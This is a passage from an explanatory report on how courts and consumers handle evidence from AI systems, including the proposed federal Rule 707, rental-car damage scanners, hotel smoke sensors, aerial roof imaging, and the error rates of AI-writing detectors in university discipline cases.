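| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts of which a court can take judicial notice, such as a distance on Google Maps |
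| Definition of AI | None | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set |

According to the draft's official note, evidence such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate could replace an expert. Judges would consider whether the training data suit the population in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and what records the system keeps. They would also consider whether the opponent and independent researchers can access the system, as Roth had urged. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. But an expert could overcome that problem by describing how the system learned and showing from validation studies that it seldom errs.

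That concession matters a great deal for image models, because few engineers could say why the scanner gave the left rear door 0.78 and the lamp's reflection 0.55. If the rule required such an explanation, it would exclude findings from accurate scanners along with those from bad ones. Under the redraft, the company could rely on a good study of error rates at a comparable lot if an expert presented it or the judge found exceptional circumstances. Roth told the committee that she read "provide" as allowing an expert to submit a written statement without always appearing in person, which would lower the cost.

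One drawback of narrowing the rule to AI is that the redraft would probably have covered a modern fraud detector but not the software behind the Post Office's Horizon prosecutions. Horizon added up transactions, and it is doubtful that an accounting total is a prediction, recommendation or decision. The term "machine-generated" was clumsy, but it covered conventional software whose output people may trust only because a computer produced it.

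### Is there a problem yet?

The Justice Department told the committee in May that it preferred no rule. It thinks the problem of AI evidence offered without an expert has not yet arisen, and that judges already have the powers they need. It also objected that many common technologies combine AI with other software, and that judicial notice is too subjective a way to exempt trusted tools. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony cover sophisticated computer analysis.

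The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders already see such evidence. She said a straight copy of a phone's contents made with Cellebrite, a tool for examining phones, may need no expert. But feeding that copy into an AI tool that infers relationships between people, she said, produces the kind of analysis an expert would normally provide. Roth agreed and added that a judge can currently admit the tool's analysis through an ordinary witness, without Rule 702 scrutiny.

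The lack of reported rulings does not settle this. A defence lawyer who sees no rule to invoke may not object, and when a defendant pleads guilty, the court never rules on the evidence. But the defenders described such evidence coming into cases, which does not show that it misled a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the delay may reveal whether the problem is big enough to justify a rule. The delay would reveal more if someone were collecting examples from trial courts, since only a few will show up in appeals.

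The committee did not advance the redraft in May. Its members agreed unanimously to discuss it again in the autumn with technical experts and practising lawyers, and accepted that so many changes would require a new round of public comment. The rule could not take effect before December 2029.

The autumn meeting took place in Boston on 15 October. Its purpose, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, was to decide whether the AI drafts are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. No vote to adopt or republish Rule 707 has been reported since, and for now judges have only the existing rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the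 difficulty of defining AI.

### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, agrees that the gap exists but would close it differently. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of Bellin's forthcoming article. Bellin points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, although the hearsay rule would stop the officer from repeating a neighbour's conclusion to the same effect. He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that lawyers could use a familiar objection.

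Bellin thinks the many exceptions in hearsay law would sort good AI evidence from bad surprisingly well. One admits statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, which might favour a system with strong test results. Another covers records that a business makes routinely. A rental company could argue that its scanner reports qualify, and the renter would then have to show that the company prepared them in an untrustworthy way. Unless Bellin's scheme adjusted this exception, courts might admit the reports more easily than under Rule 707.

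The committee doubted that hearsay was the right model, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because hearsay exceptions already admit statements by people who have died or cannot testify, and Rule 806 lets the other side attack an absent speaker's credibility. A party could similarly show that the scanner gave an inconsistent result on another photograph of the same door. Bellin's idea would certainly cover a witness who simply repeats what a chatbot said. Courts would still have to define AI, and the idea's value for tools such as dent scanners would depend on how judges applied the exceptions.

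### Fabricated media

Draft Rule 901(c) deals with photographs, recordings and other items that generative AI may have fabricated but a party presents as genuine. Anyone alleging fabrication would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree, and the other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. If the rental company merely claimed that the renter's Friday phone photo was an AI fake, the claim would fail, but missing or inconsistent timestamps might support it. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Capra has suggested listing clues of that kind in the official note. The Justice Department asked how anyone could produce the initial evidence if the best fakes are undetectable, and in October a policy lawyer from OpenAI told the committee that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting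 AI images. The committee has held back partly because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey reported a deepfake challenge, though the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. Courts can already punish fabrication. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge dismissed a lawsuit after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video of a witness.

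### Louisiana and Ontario

Louisiana changed its civil procedure law without waiting for the federal committee. Since August 2025, lawyers there have had to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. Lawyers who offer evidence without disclosing that it is false or artificially manipulated risk sanctions if they should have known. This duty would not help the renter much, because the scanner's report is authentic whether or not there is a dent, and a lawyer could truthfully vouch for where it came from. Another limit is that the law addresses lawyers, and many people with small disputes don't have one.

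Ontario is attempting a broader set of rules. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported in early November that the province's Civil Rules Committee had draft rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and that the text was expected that month. The American committee has split the two subjects between an expert-evidence rule and an authentication rule, and has struggled to finish either. Rules of civil procedure can also specify what the parties must disclose before trial, which some commenters wanted alongside Rule 707. But they would not protect defendants in criminal cases, where American defense lawyers say the problem is already visible.

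Canadian judges apply general principles of evidence. The Canadian Judicial Council has published non-binding guidance on digital evidence that AI may have altered or created. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the Council warns judges not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, and not to dismiss such a claim without considering it. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected an unsupported claim that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

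## Inspection systems: rental cars, hotel rooms and roofs

Rental companies seldom have to persuade a judge that a damage scanner works, because they bill the renter directly and disputes usually end with a complaint to the company. The grey hatchback was a hypothetical example, but Hertz has scanned customers' cars at American airports since late 2024, and its rival Sixt also uses scanners.

### Two scans and a price

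UVeye, which supplies Hertz, says its scan captures more than 1,000 images and stores them with a timestamp so that staff can compare them with pictures from an earlier visit. The two sets won't line up exactly, because a renter returning the car may drive in a little faster, further to the left or with the front wheels turned. The software therefore first has to work out which part of the car each picture shows.

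Software can then look for changes by comparing the pictures area by area, or by searching each set for damage separately and comparing the two lists. The second method is more exposed to the risk noted in the hatchback case, because if the software misses an old dent at pickup, it can later count the dent as new even if both photographs show it.

Suppose the software finds any given dent in 96% of scans. It misses an old dent at pickup 4% of the time, and if its mistakes at pickup and return are unrelated, it will report nearly 4% of old dents as new on each rental. On a car with five old dents, the chance of at least one false finding is about 18%. A company can avoid most of these errors by keeping a list of known damage from earlier rentals, or by having someone look at both photographs before it sends a bill.

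The last step is to label the change, as a scuff for example, and price it. Outsiders know least about the pricing. In a letter to Hertz, the House Oversight Committee (2025) said it was unclear how the UVeye system assesses the cost of damage. Ismail (2025), in *This Is What Happens When Hertz's AI Scanner Finds Damage*, found no list on Hertz's website of typical costs for different kinds of damage.

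### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspection software can miss existing damage at pickup and flag it at return, so a renter is billed for damage they didn't cause. Couch-Friedman (2026), a consumer advocate, took up the case of John Stachura, who rented a BMW from Sixt in Manchester, England, drove it 16 miles and returned it within a day. Sixt billed him £1,659 for a scrape he had photographed before leaving. Sixt's pickup images also showed the scrape, but the software had flagged it only at return. Sixt demanded payment for eight weeks and threatened legal action, then cancelled the charge after Couch-Friedman sent the pictures to an executive.

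Couch-Friedman writes that every scanner error she had seen so far had this cause. People come to her with complaints, so her files can't show how often scanners go wrong. But they suggest that better cameras would not have helped these customers, because the existing photographs were clear enough to disprove the claims.

Two other Sixt bills relied on photographs from the wrong day. Ismail's *It's Not Just Hertz* (2025) describes a customer whom Sixt billed $605.82 for a scuffed wheel. The photograph Sixt sent as proof was dated the day of pickup. Another customer, facing a $650 claim, had returned the car on a stormy day and noticed that the car in the pictures was dry. Sixt dropped both claims. Sixt says on its website that staff review what the scanner flags before the company issues a claim, but if staff reviewed these two, they missed that the photographs were from the wrong day.

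Elliott (2026), in *Guilty until proven innocent*, reports that 17 minutes after a customer in Atlanta returned a car, Hertz billed the customer $350 for two dents in the hood without supplying any "before" photographs. A single scan can show that a car has a dent, but not when the dent appeared.

Dirt, water and glare can also make the two scans differ. UVeye told Vision Systems Design that snow, rain, dust and low light were among its biggest technical challenges, and that it dealt with them through weatherproof equipment, its own lighting and site visits by field teams. On its website, it promises consistent results in "most weather conditions". Rental companies usually wash cars before handing them over, so mud is more likely to appear in the return scan, where the software can mistake it for new damage. Dirt can also hide a real scratch, which the next renter may then have to explain.

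Even two perfect scans can't rule out damage by an attendant if the renter hands over the car an hour before the return scan. Hertz puts its scanners at the lot's gates, which shortens the time between scan and handover when the renter drives through both on leaving and on returning. Comparing the timestamps on both scans with the times on the rental receipt would show whether someone else had the car between the two scans.

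### Hertz and UVeye

Hertz first used the scanners at Atlanta's airport in autumn 2024 and announced its partnership with UVeye in April 2025. It had them at six American airports by July and ten by late August. Ismail reported that Hertz expected to reach 100 of its roughly 1,600 American airport locations by the end of 2025.

The bill that drew the most attention went to a man named Patrick, who had rented a Volkswagen in Atlanta from Thrifty, a Hertz brand. Minutes after he returned it, a web app showed him a one-inch scuff on a rear wheel and a $440 charge. The total included a $125 processing fee, which Hertz defined as the cost "to detect and estimate the damage", and $65 that it defined as a contribution to the cost of handling the claim.

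| Renter | Finding | Repair | Fees | Total | Outcome in press reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick | One-inch wheel scuff | $250 | $190 | $440 | Unpaid when Ismail wrote |
| Kelly Rogers | Dent in a front door | $80 | $115 | $195 | Hertz reviewed the claim and stood by it |
| Adam Foley | Two small dents | $160 (apparently $80 each) | $190 | $350 | Hertz waived the charge |

The app offered Patrick $52 off if he accepted responsibility and paid within two days, or $32.50 off within a week. He wanted to ask about the charge first, but the chatbot could not connect him to an agent and could only flag his claim for one to look at later. Thrifty could take up to ten days to answer an email, so both discounts could expire before anyone replied. He turned them down, saying that $30 was not worth accepting responsibility for.

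Rogers's case is harder to judge. She, her husband and the Hertz employee who inspected their minivan found no damage when the couple returned it, according to The Star's *AI is making sure you pay for that ding on your rental car* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report. The couple received the bill after they had gone through airport security. Rogers thought the mark in the photograph could have been a shadow. Hertz's review confirmed a new dent, but Hertz was reviewing its own claim.

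Hertz's accounts of human review have varied. In July 2025, a spokesperson said that an employee looked at a report only if the customer objected after getting the bill. Representative Nancy Mace wrote in the House committee's letter of 20 August that Hertz was apparently the only American rental company that billed for damage without human review. By January 2026, a spokesperson had assured Couch-Friedman that Hertz did not use the scanners without human oversight. Yet Elliott reported in October 2026 that when a customer disputed a $4,567 bill for 11 dents and asked for a person to check it, a claims specialist replied, "There will not be a human review for this claim." The bill included $497 for loss of use, although the repair estimate listed zero days for the repair. When Elliott intervened, Hertz said the claim was valid. It added that its loss-of-use figures were estimates and that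 its claims team had contacted the customer about that charge.

Mace asked for a staff briefing. Senator Blumenthal (2025) sent ten written questions on 26 August and wanted answers by 16 September. He asked how accurate the scanners and the employees were, how Hertz measured this, and what minimum accuracy it had been willing to accept. He also asked how many claims customers had appealed, how many they had settled within the discount period, and how many involved cars on which an employee had seen no damage. The last figure would be especially useful because it counts cases in which Hertz already has an employee's finding that contradicts the scanner's.

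Neither Hertz nor the senator appears to have published a reply. Hertz answered publicly in CBS News' *Behind the controversial AI tech used to inspect rental vehicles for damages*, saying that manual inspection had been "subjective and inconsistent" and that more than 97% of over 675,000 scanned rentals showed no billable damage. It also told CBS that it had waived Foley's charge. Foley, who advises companies on using AI, believed the charge would have stood without national news coverage.

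Regulators have said little since. In April 2026 Jack Schlossberg, then a candidate for Congress, called on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate. Auto Rental News' *Why Is JFK's Grandson Interested In Your Rental Fleets?* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesman refused to say whether there was an investigation. The article also urged rental companies to regulate themselves before politicians did it for them. According to The Autopian, a law firm's website had called the charges "potentially bogus". None of the disputes in these press accounts produced a court ruling. Companies that backed down usually did so because a journalist had called or the customer had spotted a mistake in the company's photographs.

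### What the industry can show

The industry reasonably complains that an employee inspecting a car with a clipboard may be tired or in a hurry, and leaves little record for anyone to check. If the employee misses a dent, the next renter may get the blame. A scan at each handover should protect that renter, and Hertz says this is one purpose of its scans.

The published figures do not show that it works this way in practice. Hertz's 97% means the scanners produced billable findings on fewer than about 20,000 of the 675,000 rentals. That limits how many customers Hertz could have billed wrongly, but it does not show what share of the findings were wrong, because the percentage would be the same whether every finding was correct or half were reflections mistaken for damage.

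UVeye told Vision Systems Design that its system identifies 96% of vehicle defects, against 24% for manual inspection. It has also advertised that the system detects five times as much damage as manual checks. The two claims can't both describe the same test, because five times 24% is 120%. Another UVeye page, which isn't specific to rental cars, gives the improvement as more than 10%. The figures may come from different vehicles and different kinds of defect, but UVeye doesn't explain the discrepancy. Carscoops' *This Michigan Dealer Group Will Scan Your Car For Free With AI* noted in September 2026 that the company was still claiming 96% accuracy without explaining how it calculated the figure.

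The manual figure also affects how much an employee's note of no damage counts. In the earlier hatchback example, employees missed only one new dent in five, so such a note made the scanner's finding more likely wrong than right. If employees miss 76% of dents, the same note lowers the probability of new damage only from 66% to about 60%. So if UVeye's comparison is sound, Hertz would have a good answer to Rogers's point about the employee, which is another reason to publish the study behind the comparison.

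Other claims are about money. UVeye has advertised "6X higher total value of damage captured", and its *All-in-One Car Rental Platform* page offers to automate billing and "increase recovery rates". The Washington Times (2025) quotes the head of Ravin AI, another scanner company, as saying that automated scans recover an additional 20% on average for damage per rental. Some of that money presumably comes from renters who caused real damage and would previously not have been charged, and some may come from marks that companies once treated as wear and tear. Recovery rates also rise when renters pay for damage they didn't cause.

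Rental companies partly decide how small a mark counts as damage. UVeye told CBS that it calibrates its scanners to detect different levels of damage for each client. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Rental car companies using AI to catch car damage, billing customers*, Hertz's website sets the threshold for scratches and scuffs at over one inch, though some customers say they paid for smaller marks. Patrick's one-inch scuff was right at that threshold. In a September 2025 article, Auto Rental News suggested that companies ignore scratches under an inch, charge only the repair cost, and give renters a copy of the inspection before they leave the lot.

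The best evidence in the industry's favour comes from its critics. Couch-Friedman says the scanners' clear, timestamped pictures made it easy to defend every customer she helped. With the old clipboard inspections, Stachura would have had only his own photographs. The scanners are therefore a good way to collect evidence. UVeye, which supplies them to Hertz, advises that the results should support the judgement of trained staff, not replace it. Hertz ignored this advice early on by billing customers before staff had checked the results.

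### Paying before proving

If Hertz sued Rogers for $195, it would have to prove that the dent appeared during her rental. But it doesn't need to sue if it can charge her card. Elliott describes rental companies as both prosecutor and judge, because they decide whether the renter caused the damage, set the price, charge the card and hear the appeal. A renter who still objects has to bring the case, with the cost and delay that involves, even if the law would have put the burden of proof on the company.

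Rental companies also issue disputed damage charges without scanners. Elliott's main example is a man whose Alamo car in France showed a tyre-pressure warning minutes after pickup. He photographed it, and a company manager confirmed in writing that the light had been on, but Alamo still charged him $752 for the tyre. Automated scanners make such charges much cheaper to issue, especially if no employee has to review them.

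The quick-payment discount adds to the pressure to pay. Hertz offered to accept $130 from Rogers if she paid within a day. Suppose a renter in her position is sure she did nothing wrong and thinks she has a 70% chance of getting the $195 bill cancelled. Disputing it would cost her $58.50 on average (30% of $195), which is $71.50 less than the discounted price. But if the dispute would take several evenings of emails, she might sensibly pay the $130 even though she doesn't owe it.

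Paid bills are therefore poor evidence of damage. A company that counted every payment as a confirmed finding would overstate its scanner's accuracy. ShotSpotter's figure had a similar weakness because it depended on police reporting errors. Blumenthal requested the number of customers who settled during the discount period, which would help show how serious this problem is.

Rental companies have a reason to charge first. Renters fly home, some would ignore any invoice, and no company would sue a stranger in another state over $80. The same costs that keep renters out of court would let careless drivers avoid paying. But a company could address this by holding the charge for a couple of weeks while the renter sees both photographs and an employee looks at them. Renters can also dispute the charge through their card issuer, but Couch-Friedman warns that the company can still send the debt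 to collectors and ban the customer. The Washington Times reports that Sixt sent disputed charges to a collection agency even when it had not sent the customer any photographs or an invoice.

### What contracts and statutes require

American rental contracts commonly make the renter responsible for damage during the rental, no matter who caused it, unless the renter has bought a waiver. They also commonly let the company charge the renter's card. Foley complained that he didn't want to worry about driving behind a truck that kicks up a rock. Under such a contract, a renter without a waiver is responsible for the chip, and the company needs to prove only that it appeared during the rental and what it costs to repair.

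State law can override parts of the contract. Section 396-z of New York's General Business Law bars a rental company from requiring payment for damage until the renter has agreed to the cost and to being liable, or until both have been legally determined. If a renter disputes a scan, the company therefore can't charge first and has to decide whether the claim is worth pursuing, with the renter as the defendant.

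California's Civil Code caps the administrative charge at $50 when parts and labour come to between $100 and $500, and allows none when they come to $100 or less. Under that rule, Patrick's $190 in fees would have fallen to $50 and Rogers's $115 to nothing, but both rented in Georgia, where it didn't apply. Such a cap also reduces the incentive to bill for tiny marks, since a company can't add a $115 fee to an $80 dent.

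These rules deal more with payment and price than with proof. They don't require the company to keep its pickup images, disclose the threshold or state the scanner's error rate. A renter who wants the company penalised for a false bill may have to rely on general consumer protection statutes. In Massachusetts, for example, chapter 93A lets a court double or triple the damages for a wilful or knowing violation, which can make a small claim worth bringing.

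### Smoke in a hotel room

Some hotels put air sensors in guest rooms and charge a cleaning fee when the software flags the readings as smoking. A typical sensor shines light through the air and measures how much of it the particles scatter. Smoke scatters light, but so do steam from a shower and droplets of hairspray. The software therefore classifies the pattern by how quickly the readings rise and fall, sometimes along with other measurements.

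Guests who say they have never smoked have disputed fees of several hundred dollars. They are in a weaker position than a car renter because the raw input is numbers that few people can interpret. A hotel may show them a graph or the time of an alert, which proves that the reading rose but not why, and by then the air has cleared. A housekeeper's note that the room smelled of smoke, had ash in it or smelled normal would be independent evidence.

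The hotel could strengthen its case by testing the sensor in similar rooms while people shower, dry their hair and use hairspray without smoking. American rules don't generally require such a test before a hotel charges a smoking fee. The FTC's rule on unfair or deceptive fees, in force since May 2025, requires hotels to include mandatory charges in the advertised price and forbids them to misrepresent fees in their offers and advertisements. The rule can help a guest who didn't know about the fee, but it doesn't settle whether anyone smoked.

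### Roofs from above

Home insurers buy pictures taken from aeroplanes, drones and satellites, and use software to look for missing shingles, overhanging branches and other signs of risk. The insurer may then raise the premium, demand repairs or refuse to renew the policy. An image can be out of date or show the neighbour's house, and software can mistake shade or harmless staining for wear. Unlike a hotel guest, the homeowner can usually still check the finding by paying a roofer to inspect the roof.

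The legal position is less favourable to homeowners because the insurer isn't claiming a debt, so it doesn't have to prove in court that the roof is bad before it declines to renew the policy. State laws usually limit the reasons for cancelling a policy midway through its term but give insurers more freedom at renewal if they give notice. California requires at least 75 days' notice and the reasons for non-renewal. If the only reason given is "roof condition", the owner knows what to dispute but needs the dated image to check whether the insurer has the right roof.

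Insurance regulators have gone further than those responsible for hotels or rental cars. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the association of state regulators, adopted a model bulletin that many states have since issued. Regulators in those states expect insurers to have a written programme for governing their AI systems, including testing and oversight of data and models bought from vendors, and may ask for the records. Pennsylvania's insurance department has also cautioned insurers against dropping homeowners solely because of discolouration in an aerial picture. The caution addresses whether a visible mark makes the house riskier to insure, which the image software can't determine.

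### A cracked table on Airbnb

The people in all these disputes could at least assume that the camera or sensor had recorded something real, but a London academic who rented a Manhattan apartment through Airbnb in 2025 could not. In August, the Guardian reported that her host had claimed more than £12,000 for damage, including a cracked coffee table. She denied causing the damage and pointed out that the crack looked different in two photographs of the same table, which suggested that someone had altered them, perhaps with AI.

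Airbnb first told her to pay £5,314, saying it had reviewed the photographs. After the newspaper asked questions, Airbnb accepted her appeal and eventually refunded the full cost of her stay, about £4,300. It said it could not verify the images and warned the host, who had not responded to the newspaper. The inconsistency is strong evidence against the claim, but it does not establish who made the changes or with what tool.

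A perfect damage detector would not have helped her, because each picture did show a crack. Airbnb needed to check where the pictures came from, for example by asking for the original files and a live video of the table. A host who photographs the damage and stands to receive the money has an obvious opportunity to alter the evidence. A fixed scanner that uploads its images automatically leaves less opportunity for tampering, particularly if the renter receives a copy of the first scan before driving away.

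## Detection systems: AI-writing detectors and face matching

An AI-writing detector has to infer from the wording alone how someone produced an essay. A rental company can compare earlier and later photos of a car door, but a teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay has no earlier version to check. Ordinary plagiarism software matches an essay against existing texts, so the teacher can read the copied passage in its source. The law firm Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* explains that AI detectors can't do this. A chatbot composes new text each time, and the same request can produce two different essays.

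### What a writing detector measures

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model goes through the essay and computes, for each word, how probable that word was given the words before it. The usual summary is called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(word, given the preceding words))

Here *n* is the number of words. If the model gave every word a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so their text usually scores low, and a simple detector flags anything below a cut-off. But people write predictable prose too, especially in lab reports or when they have a small vocabulary in a second language.

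Other detectors are classifiers, trained on large collections of human and AI text to learn which features go with each label. They use more than one measure, but they may learn to react to a polished style as well as to a text's origin.

The percentages that detectors report also mean different things. GPTZero, a commercial detector, estimates the probability that a text is AI-written, human-written or mixed, and picks the most likely label, according to Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. Turnitin, which many universities use, reports the share of an essay's prose that it attributes to AI. A Turnitin score of 100% therefore means that the software labelled the whole essay as AI text, not that the essay is certain to be AI-written.

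Neither figure is the probability that the student cheated. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones. If 30% of the essays in a take-home assignment are AI-written, about 97% of the flags are right. If only 1% of the essays are AI-written, perhaps because students worked in a supervised room, about 45% of the flags are right. Even a correct flag may not show that a student broke the rules, since some courses let students use AI to fix grammar or translate a phrase.

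### Measured error rates

The best-known warning about AI-writing detectors comes from a 2023 study in which researchers ran seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English-language test. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. False flags fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and rose when it simplified the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays. This is good evidence that those seven detectors were reacting to word choice, but weaker evidence about the tools universities use now.

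Isley and colleagues tested a current tool, GPTZero, on a much larger sample of 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The applications were submitted between 2020 and 2025, and each included five essays. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could use ChatGPT. The researchers did not find a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. GPTZero's maker gave them free access, but that matters less than usual here because the older essays clearly predate ChatGPT.

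The result applies to GPTZero's strictest setting, which counts only high-confidence "AI written" labels. A teacher who acts on weaker flags should expect more mistakes. The result also comes from one programme's applicants, whose admissions essays may not resemble a first-year student's homework.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, got very different results from 13 publicly available research detectors. They used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each paired with a version corrected by a professional human editor. One of the three works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents. The table gives some of their results for documents from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human-written, so they counted every flag as a mistake.

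| Detector | Method | Wrongly flagged before editing | Wrongly flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Word predictability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | Classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison of model probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Comparison of model probabilities | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

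A detector that flags every document is useless at that setting, and the cut-off may be wrong for academic prose. The editing results are more informative. The same corrections by the same human editors made MAGE less likely to flag the text and LastDE+ more likely to, although the author and the content stayed the same. Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native speakers, so their figures don't show that the detectors treat non-native writers worse. This part of the test contained no AI text, so the 0.0% for Binoculars doesn't show that it catches AI text. The study did not cover Turnitin or GPTZero.

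The direction of any bias may depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than native speakers' essays, the reverse of the English pattern. A detector that flags predictable text would be less likely to single out the non-native speakers' essays.

The commercial tools do worse when people mix their own writing with AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that, in a test on published abstracts, GPTZero flagged 38–49% of texts that AI had only lightly edited, and Pangram flagged 64–80%. Yet more than 96% of AI rewrites got past both detectors after being run through a "humanizer", a tool that disguises AI text. A student who used a permitted grammar aid could therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who cheated and used a humanizer, and a clean result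 is weak evidence of honesty.

AI detectors have no single error rate, so a disciplinary panel needs the rate for the tool and setting that produced the flag. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against one detector company, Workado, over its advertised accuracy.

### *Newby v. Adelphi University*

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University on Long Island, handed in a history essay. Newby has autism, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. According to Newsday, Oelze also thought the essay didn't sound like Newby or any other college student.

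Newby denied it. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both rated it human-written. The university's academic integrity officer still found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible by default. The same officer rejected Newby's appeal, writing that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

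Newby sued, and in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) a New York trial judge annulled both decisions. She ordered the university to expunge the violation from his record and cancelled the penalty. New York courts review academic cases, rather than retry them, by asking whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. Judge Marber found that Adelphi had done both.

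She thought Oelze's email undermined the accusation and left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". The university's rules also promised an adviser of the student's choice, a meaningful opportunity to be heard, and findings based on the preponderance of the information (more likely than not). Newby got no adviser, and the officer did not consider the two contrary results. The officer also heard the appeal against his own decision, which made the right of appeal meaningless.

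Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin is accurate or whether Newby had used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found he did not use AI to cheat. Adelphi's court papers called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool", but the judge did not need to test that claim. A university that considered all three reports, explained why it preferred Turnitin's, and sent the appeal to somebody new might well have kept its finding.

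The contrary results still deserved attention, though. Suppose a fifth of essays are AI-written, and each of three detectors catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one detector flags an essay, the probability that AI wrote it is about 95%. If the other two then clear it, and the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the probability falls to about 45%. But an accused student can try many detectors and submit only the favourable results. A panel could prevent this by choosing the other detectors itself before anyone sees their scores.

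Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs. The immediate penalty was only a workshop, but a second finding could have led to expulsion.

### The Minnesota expulsion

On 2 February 2026, five days after the Adelphi ruling, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld a much heavier penalty. Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, had taken an exam in August 2024 that allowed class materials but prohibited AI. The four faculty members who graded it suspected he had used AI. One of them entered the questions into an AI program and saw similarities between its answers and Yang's.

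*U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) describes a much fuller process than Newby's. Yang sent a 35-page reply and had an advocate at a formal hearing, where both sides presented exhibits and questioned witnesses. The panel unanimously found it more likely than not that he had used AI, and expelled him. It accepted that the graders could recognise AI writing, and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. It did not rely on AI-detection evidence. Yang objected that the panel had admitted AI-generated material and an AI-probability score, but the court saw no breach of the university's procedures and held that substantial evidence supported the finding.

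The graders' ability to spot AI writing is probably the weakest item on that list. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays and measured how well their ratings separated the ones GPTZero had labelled AI from the rest. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would rank the one labelled AI as more suspicious about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yang's graders were better placed than the officers because they knew the subject and had the exam questions. But two good answers to the same question will often resemble each other, so a student's answer resembling an AI program's means little unless somebody also checks how closely the other students' answers resemble the program's.

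The irrelevant sources are better evidence because another economist can look them up and dispute whether they are irrelevant. Inconsistent testimony is harder to weigh, since an honest student who fears expulsion may also contradict himself.

Neither court decided for itself whether the student had used AI. The outcomes differed mainly because Minnesota's panel heard the student's case and gave reasons that didn't depend on a score. Yang also lost in federal court in October 2025. According to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, the judge found that the notice, advocate, hearing and appeal Yang had received satisfied due process, and that his procedural claims were premature because he had not exhausted his remedies in Minnesota. Some of his other lawsuits were still open in February 2026.

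Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* describes a complaint against Yale by an executive MBA student whom the university suspended after GPTZero flagged his final exam. He says the accusation is false and the detector is biased. To decide that claim, a court might have to examine the detector's error rates, which the judges in the Adelphi and Minnesota cases could avoid.

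### The student ombudsman

Students in England and Wales can take a complaint to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), without hiring a lawyer. The OIA's *Casework note* says that universities have to prove misconduct and students don't have to disprove it. It says universities should give the student all the relevant evidence, including detector reports, and weigh the software's output against other information. They should also consider whether the student's disability or first language could have biased their assumptions about the writing.

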